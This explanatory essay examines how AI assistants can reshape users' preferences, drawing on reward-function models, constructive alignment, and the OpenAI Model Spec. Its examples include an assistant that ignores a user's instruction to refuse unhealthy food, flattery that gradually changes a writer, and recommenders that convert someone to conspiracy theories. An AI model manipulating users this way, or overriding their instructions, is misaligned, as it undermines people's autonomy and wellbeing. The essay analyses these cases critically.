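If an assistant praises the writer every evening for a year, she may come to want nothing but praise. If someone then asked her to reflect on that year, she would probably say she was glad of it. Later ratings exposed the shopping chatbots because the customers still wanted 8K when they got home, but such ratings wouldn't expose an assistant that had changed what the writer wanted.

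*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her instruction and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards satisfaction and changing the person can be the easiest way to produce it.

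### Two evenings, three answers

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ that a person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action a can then change both the situation s and the person, with probabilities

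T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next situation and the next cognitive state. The same reply can get one score from the writer as she is tonight and another from the writer as she will be next year, so a developer has to decide which score counts.

Suppose an assistant comments on a writer's drafts on two evenings, using the same style both times. At first, an evening of blunt comments is worth 6 to her, an evening of gentle comments 4, and an evening of flattery −1. One evening of gentle comments would raise their value to her to 9 from then on, and one evening of flattery would raise its value to 10.

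| Style | First evening, as she values it then | Second evening, as she values it then | Total by her initial preferences | Total moment by moment | Total by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gentle | 4 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Flattering | −1 | 10 | −2 | 9 | 20 |

Blunt comments are best by her initial preferences, gentle ones by her preferences at each moment, and flattery by her final preferences. In the last column, even the first evening of flattery is worth 10, although she disliked it at the time.

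The moment-by-moment answer also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Blunt comments score highest over one evening, and gentle comments score highest over two to five. Gentle comments and flattery tie at 49 over six evenings, and flattery scores highest after that. Carroll and colleagues generalize this by proving that, in simple cases with two cognitive states, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always influence a person if her average reward after the influence is higher than the best average she could get without it.

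In these totals, a 10 from the flattered writer counts as much as a 10 from the original one. Carroll and colleagues point out that such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves are contested.

### Eight objectives and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give an assistant. They find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or can make the assistant too cautious to help.

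| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence pays once later gains exceed its early cost |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | She can't outgrow her old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help her do better than that |
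| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as her preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later effects | The assistant can't foresee the harm it does |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | A single objecting version can rule out help |

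Some existing methods resemble these objectives, at least under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Under initial reward, the assistant serves the preferences a person started with, so it gains nothing by making them easier to please. But a therapy chatbot that did this might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a client would otherwise have come to question. Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant motivates him to become one, and keeps him at it after he finds that he hates the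 life. Natural shifts reward, which uses the preferences he would have had without the assistant, gives the same result because he would have kept his ambition.

Ignoring long-term effects doesn't solve the problem either. A system that maximizes only immediate clicks will choose clickbait, even though it later makes readers distrust the site. One that plans further ahead can avoid this.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious about harm. Every version of the person that the assistant could bring about must like the result at least as much as having no assistant. Among the options that pass, the assistant picks one it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Suppose having no assistant is worth 0 to the writer. Flattery fails because at the start she values it at −1. Blunt comments also fail if a flattered version of her would value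 them below 0, even though an assistant that gave only blunt comments would never produce that version. Gentle comments pass if every version of her would value them at 0 or more, and otherwise the assistant must stay silent.

Two other examples suggest that no formula of this kind can be right in every case. Bob values each day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100. Once he is persuaded by them, he values each day with them at 100. Over three days, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total real-time reward of 100 (−100 + 100 + 100), compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

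Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat them alike. To tell them apart, a developer needs other information, such as how the change came about or whether the person had agreed to it.

### The anchoring problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that help people live up to their own values. Such an adviser would keep one model of who its user is and another of who he wants to become, and give advice meant to narrow the gap.

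Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks an AI assistant whether to eat the meat dish that a generous host has offered him. The assistant reminds him of his ideals, and he replies that they aren't his. The assistant may have misunderstood him, his values may have changed, or he may still hold those ideals and be making excuses. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but he could say either as an excuse.

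Lang calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser that holds a person to their original values ("drops anchor") misses real changes, while one that accepts whatever they say now ("chases the horizon") indulges every lapse.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser gives the benefit of the doubt to values that the man has endorsed after deliberation. It asks why they no longer seem right to him, and whether he has lived up to them before when they felt too demanding. He has to justify the claim that his values have changed, but not the new values themselves. An abrupt, major and poorly explained change needs more support than a minor one with a clear motive.

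This is a sensible way to protect the writer from a weak moment, but it protects less well against the adviser. A year of flattery could change the writer in small steps that each need little justification. Sharma and colleagues saw gradual change even within single conversations. Most of the conversations that could distort a user's beliefs escalated, typically as the user built on each confirmation from Claude.

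Lang acknowledges that an adviser could unduly shape a user's values. For example, a user might believe a false description of herself because the adviser seems to know her well, and then gradually change to fit it. Lang suggests that advisers should by default stick to factual claims in neutral wording, unless the user wants something else. That would rule out flattery, but an adviser can still influence people by choosing which facts to mention.

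### Constructive alignment and the flattered writer

Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people's preferences and propose limits on how they do it. Under their framework, constructive alignment, an assistant tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values shouldn't conflict too much.
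- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with the path that led there.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect her preferences shouldn't be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

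The endorsement constraint has the form

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole path, θ_T is her cognitive state at the end, D is her dissatisfaction with the path as judged from that state, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will allow.

Flattery passes this test easily. If the flattered writer now values nothing more than flattery, she would not prefer to have taken any other path, so D is zero. Blunt and gentle comments also pass if each leaves her preferring the style she got. Every style can produce a writer who endorses it, so the test gives the assistant no reason to choose one over another.

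Flattery can also satisfy the coherence constraint. The writer's wish for comfort at first conflicts with her wish to write better, but the conflict disappears if a year of praise wears away that ambition.

Bounded influence is more useful here. Suppose that without flattery she would ask for praise on 5% of evenings, and that each week of flattery adds one percentage point. A two-point limit on weekly change would never stop this increase. Kanwal and Tran describe one of their limits as a cap on single-step shifts, but their formula measures the total change from the baseline at each step. If that total were capped at 20 points, the flattery would exceed the cap in week 21.

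A teacher who slowly gives a student a love of poetry also changes her preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for judging educational systems, but the verdict then depends on who picks the baseline. It is also hard to know how one person would have changed without the assistant. In the kidney study, some people's judgments seemed to drift between sessions with no assistant involved.

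The constraint on factual errors can catch flattery that works by deceiving the writer. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose she used to give a chapter a 20% chance with a publisher and now says 70%. If the publisher rejects it, her error is 0.49 instead of 0.04. One rejection could be bad luck, but a run of them would show that she had become overconfident. The score would not detect the change in a writer who still knows exactly how weak her chapters are but has stopped caring.

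Kanwal and Tran don't specify the tolerances or most of the measurements, and they don't present the five constraints as the only correct ones. Together, the constraints are stricter than endorsement alone. But if flattery changed the writer slowly, without misleading her about her work, the main constraint against it would be a limit on influence that could also stop a good teacher.

### Which changes are legitimate?

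*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. By that standard, a developer would also be wrong to avoid the problem by preventing preferences from changing at all. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. Four criteria could help draw the line, though none is enough alone.

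**Openness.** The writer should know that the assistant may change what she wants, and in which direction. Developers could test whether an influence depends on being hidden by telling a random half of users that the assistant tends to praise their work. If those users came to want praise as much as the others did, secrecy wouldn't explain the change. That result wouldn't show that the influence was legitimate, because flattery can work on people who recognise it.

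**Reasons she can assess.** Suppose the assistant tells her that she abandons most drafts after blunt comments. She can check that against her files, and if it is true and she then asks for gentler comments, her new preference is based on a fact. Researchers can also check such facts and score forecasts, but it is harder to tell whether the reasons she gives are the ones that changed her mind. Requiring reasons for every change would be too strict, since Diana comes to want exercise by doing it, without hearing an argument.

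**Reversibility.** *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that people need to be able to refuse or leave a system and to revise their aims. A developer can check directly whether the writer can change the assistant's style or take her drafts and history elsewhere. With her consent, the developer could also switch her to an assistant that doesn't flatter and see whether she starts asking for criticism again. If she doesn't, the change has lasted, but good changes can also be hard to undo, such as learning to hear when a sentence is clumsy.

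**Acceptance by the earlier self.** Franklin and colleagues stress preference-change preferences, which are people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. These are the easiest to record, because a developer can ask about them before the assistant has any influence. They could also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana may have signed up for the trainer knowing that she would resist it when tired, whereas Bob never agreed to become a conspiracy theorist. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person can express such preferences only indirectly, through the scores she gives to actions.

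The earlier self shouldn't have a veto, though. A prejudiced man might refuse in advance any change that would rid him of his prejudice. The writer might refuse any change that would make her want gentle comments because she has never had good ones. Her earlier answer shows whether she accepted the change, but not whether she was right.

Developers can measure how much an assistant changes people on average by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing what they ask for months later. This evidence would be valuable because the ability of AI agents to reshape preferences is "as yet only poorly understood", according to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). But even if a trial found that flattery made users 20 percentage points more likely to ask for praise, it couldn't show whether this particular writer would have tired of criticism on her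 own.

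## What should an assistant do when the choice and the estimated preference disagree?

An assistant often has to act on a guess about the person it is helping.

Suppose a man usually buys flexible train tickets. Tonight he tells his assistant to buy the cheapest ticket for Friday, which the rail company won't change or refund. The assistant could respond in five ways:

| Response | What the assistant does |
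|---|---|
| Comply | Buys the cheap ticket |
| Comply and mention the conflict | Buys it and tells him that, unlike his usual tickets, it isn't refundable |
| Ask | Checks with him before buying |
| Delay | Holds the order for an hour, then buys the ticket unless he cancels |
| Act on the estimate | Buys a flexible ticket |

### What each response costs

Some made-up numbers show how to compare these responses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the request is a mistake, because he hasn't noticed the restriction. Following a mistaken request costs him 10. Wrongly overruling him costs 5, because he pays for flexibility he doesn't want. A question costs 0.5 in time and annoyance. The expected losses are:

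- Comply: 0.2 × 10 = 2
- Act on the estimate: 0.8 × 5 = 4
- Ask: 0.5, if his answer is always right

With these losses, asking is best when the chance of a mistake is between 5% and 90%. If the assistant can't ask, acting on the estimate is better than complying only when that chance is above one in three.

Even that makes overruling look better than it is, because the calculation leaves out any harm done when the assistant guesses right. A man who finds that his assistant has bought something he didn't ask for may stop trusting it with his money. If that loss of trust adds 3 units of harm every time the assistant overrules him, asking is better than overruling, however likely it is that his choice was a mistake. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would need to be more than 53% sure his choice was a mistake before overruling him.

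Mentioning the conflict after buying the ticket doesn't help, because he can't return it. It works better for something he can undo, such as a restaurant booking that he can cancel at a loss of 1. If reading a note adds 0.1 to the loss and the note catches 80% of his mistakes, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.66, almost as low as for asking. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a set of norms proposed by the research group Forethought, similarly recommends that an assistant giving advice state its disagreement, give a reason and move on, then help anyway because the decision is the user's. The assistant should be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high, and hold back if the comment would seem preachy or irrelevant.

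A delay helps more when people are angry or tempted than when they have misread something. If he has misread the ticket, he has no reason to look at it again within the hour. Suppose waiting adds a loss of 1, because the fare may rise, and he spots half of his mistakes. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, the same as buying the ticket at once. An hour's delay could do far more for someone who wants to send a furious email.

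### How the circumstances change the ranking

| Situation | Comply | Act on the estimate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The chance of a mistake is only 2% | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| The fare is about to rise, so asking costs 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Following a mistake costs 100 | 20 | 4 | 0.5 |
| He gives the same answer even when it is a mistake | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The 2% row shows why an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. If it handles 20 such requests a day, he loses 10 if it always asks and 4 if it never asks. It can ask fewer questions by covering a whole class of requests at once, such as whether he wants the cheapest ticket for day trips. If the answer settles ten bookings, the loss from asking is 0.05 per booking.

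When a decision is urgent, the delay from asking does more harm, so the assistant should usually do what the person said. It should overrule them only if they are probably making a mistake and the mistake would do serious harm, as with Bernheim's pedestrian who steps in front of a bus.

Carrying out a mistaken request can do far more harm when the action is irreversible. Suppose the man asks the assistant to delete what seems to be the only copy of his photographs. If he doesn't reply to its question, the assistant can leave the files alone. This overrules him for a day, but he can still delete them tomorrow, whereas deleting them now could be a permanent mistake. In September 2025 OpenAI added a similar principle to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an assistant acting for someone should prefer reversible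 steps and disclose irreversible ones. It should also stay within the actions and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, like a consultant with a written scope of work.

OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a page of release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent pay for things. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. Users should catch a wrong item or a surprising price this way, but they will catch fewer mistakes if they buy so often that they approve without reading.

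### A better answer, or the same one again

The last row of the table is the most important, because asking helps only if the answer is better than the first choice. Let q be the share of mistakes that a question catches. The expected loss from asking is

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − q) × 10

The expected loss from asking is below 2, the loss from complying, only if q, the share of mistakes the question catches, is above 25%. Asking can also lead people to abandon good choices. If "Are you sure?" makes the man abandon one correct request in ten, the expected loss from asking rises by 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the question then has to catch more than 45% of mistakes.

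A question is most useful when it gives the person a fact they lacked. "This ticket isn't refundable. Shall I buy it?" is better than "Are you sure?" because it points out the possible mistake. But the Spanish learner who asks for videos on Monday evening already knows about her lesson. If the assistant asks whether she would rather study, she will probably say no for the same reason she asked for videos, so her answer is another momentary choice.

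The man either noticed the restriction or didn't, and he and the assistant would agree afterwards on which. Whether the learner is making a mistake, though, depends on which of her preferences counts. An assistant that puts a 20% chance on "mistake" has already assumed that either her Sunday preference or her Monday preference counts, and a more accurate probability wouldn't justify that assumption.

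### "Do not let me order after midnight"

One way to avoid this problem is to let the person decide beforehand. Suppose a woman tells her assistant on Sunday not to let her order food after midnight, and at half past twelve on Tuesday night she asks for a pizza. An assistant that refuses is following the instruction she gave for exactly this situation, not an estimate of what she prefers. But she now wants to cancel the rule, and that is also her instruction.

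How well the commitment works depends mostly on who may cancel it and how quickly:

| Cancellation rule | What it does for her | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She can cancel at once | Reminds her of her plan | Wanting a pizza is enough reason to cancel |
| She can cancel after 30 minutes | Stops orders she makes on a brief impulse | She can wait it out, or cancel at half past eleven |
| She can cancel at any time, with effect from the next morning | Stops tonight's craving from undoing the rule | She may have a good reason to order tonight |
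| A friend has to agree | Adds someone who isn't hungry | The friend may be asleep, and gains power over her |
| Nobody can cancel before a fixed date | Gives the most protection | She is stuck if her life or her mind changes |

Letting her cancel from the next morning seems a reasonable default. It never binds her for more than one night, and if she has really changed her mind, she misses one pizza. Allcott and colleagues built a similar delay into their phone limits.

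The assistant should also ask about exceptions when she sets the rule. She probably didn't mean to stop herself ordering medicine for a feverish child at one in the morning. If she starts working nights and eats lunch at midnight, the reason for the rule no longer applies. Unless she has locked every other app, she can still order the pizza herself, so the assistant's refusal is often closer to a strong reminder than to a ban.

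Demand for commitments varies greatly with what people stand to lose. Most of the phone users who were offered time limits kept them. In a study published in 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen, and 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group.

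Fewer people sign up when failure costs them money. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose money went to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% opened one, and smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. Commitments can also backfire. Anett John (2020) let Filipino savers choose their own penalty for missing instalments, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted. Many had evidently misjudged what they could manage, and they paid the penalty without solving the original problem.

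This evidence supports offering commitments, but not imposing them. It also favours mild commitments, because a person who overestimates her willpower loses little from a rule that delays a pizza but can lose a lot from one that takes her savings.

A general-purpose assistant may not be able to keep such a promise. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier. Taken literally, this means the request for pizza cancels the midnight rule, although the model also has to consider the intent behind instructions. The developer of a meal-ordering app could make the rule hold by putting it in the app's instructions, which outrank the user's later request.

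### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions and values because they increasingly take consequential actions in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), who compares the old and new versions in detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged.

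In a passage from the new version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model fails people if it follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

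Of the five responses, this favours asking the user or mentioning the conflict, and rules out acting on an estimated preference against a clear request. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can.

An assistant can still use estimated preferences when the request leaves something open. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. The writer's nineteen requests for criticism are a good guide if she uploads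 a chapter and types only "thoughts?", but they aren't a reason to criticise if she types "only praise tonight".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the rewrite, explains the company's rules on flattery and engagement. By default, the model should avoid sycophancy. Users can steer its tone and even its point of view, and a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. By the same logic, the writer can ask for warmth and for comments only on what works. But the model should also be truthful by default, and only an explicit instruction can override that. A request for praise isn't clearly a request for false praise, so the model should look for things in the chapter that deserve it.

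On the day of the rewrite, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language with people who were on the free or Go plan or weren't signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model stayed the same for Plus and Pro subscribers.

OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But the dispute is over what counts as "non-beneficial". Ten videos on Monday evening may benefit the learner by her Monday preferences but not by her Sunday ones, so the company has to choose a measure of benefit before it can keep the promise.

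The guidance also doesn't specify how likely regret has to be before the model raises it. Under the quoted passage, the model may do so "when appropriate", which could mean a 5% chance for a deleted photograph and a 50% chance for a restaurant booking. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A more useful example would be a user who has heard the warning, has a record of regretting such emails and still wants to send one at midnight.

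Models don't always follow the Spec. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec in March 2026, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That average covers everything from dangerous requests to writing quality, so it doesn't show how well the models handle regret.

### Following a role instead of a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, rather than with either kind of preference, and that everyone with a stake in that role should have a say in setting the standards. A tool for one narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

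Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that once a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it means to match them. They agree with Slovic that people construct their preferences, and they see reasons and values as more basic than preferences. They add that rational choice theory doesn't help decide which preferences are acceptable. They present this as a broad critical review, not a decisive argument.

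*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which takes up their argument, explains that an annotator's choice is better understood as a judgment of how well a reply meets some standard in a given context. An annotator who likes short replies can still judge that a detailed explanation of a lease is better for a tenant. If so, asking "Which is the better explanation?" collects different information from asking "Which do you prefer?", and it would be a mistake for a developer to pool the answers.

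The standards of a role settle some cases that preferences leave open. A good shop assistant doesn't claim that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, even if the customer would be satisfied at the time of purchase. An editor who flatters a writer for a year until she wants nothing else is doing the job badly, even if she comes to enjoy it. We can judge both cases without estimating what the customer or the writer would want on reflection. Published standards also let people see what an assistant is meant to do and object to it, which is harder with a score inside a reward model.

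The obvious objection is that someone has to set the standards. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. The company also considers public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour, but says the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives. More than a billion people use AI, and most of them have had no part in negotiating any such standards.

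Consulting the public can also mean relying on preferences again. In one exercise, OpenAI had participants rank four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Those rankings are momentary choices and have all the problems of an annotator's clicks. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own scoring criteria. These are closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, because other people can assess them.

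An established role is not always a good guide either. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors thought a good doctor kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient. The role of an AI assistant is newer and broader than a doctor's, and people have had little time to agree on what it involves. According to Releasebot, the revised Model Spec no longer calls the model "the assistant", because people now use the model for a wider range of things. Standards for a changing role need regular revision, and OpenAI updated the Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026. A change to a written rule is at least easier to see than a change made by retraining a model on new clicks.

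The harder problem is that most roles include serving what the client wants. A good travel agent books the ticket the customer asks for, warns him if it isn't refundable, and remembers that he usually pays for flexibility. This works because travel agents and their customers have agreed, over many years, that the customer decides after hearing the warning. Editors and writers have no similar agreement about requests a writer makes on the evening of a rejection.

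The writer could settle the question herself by choosing the assistant's role, perhaps editor on most evenings and friend on bad ones. The company would still define each role, but she would know what to expect before she pasted in a chapter. The standard also has to cover whether asking the editor for nothing but praise switches it to the friend role for that evening.
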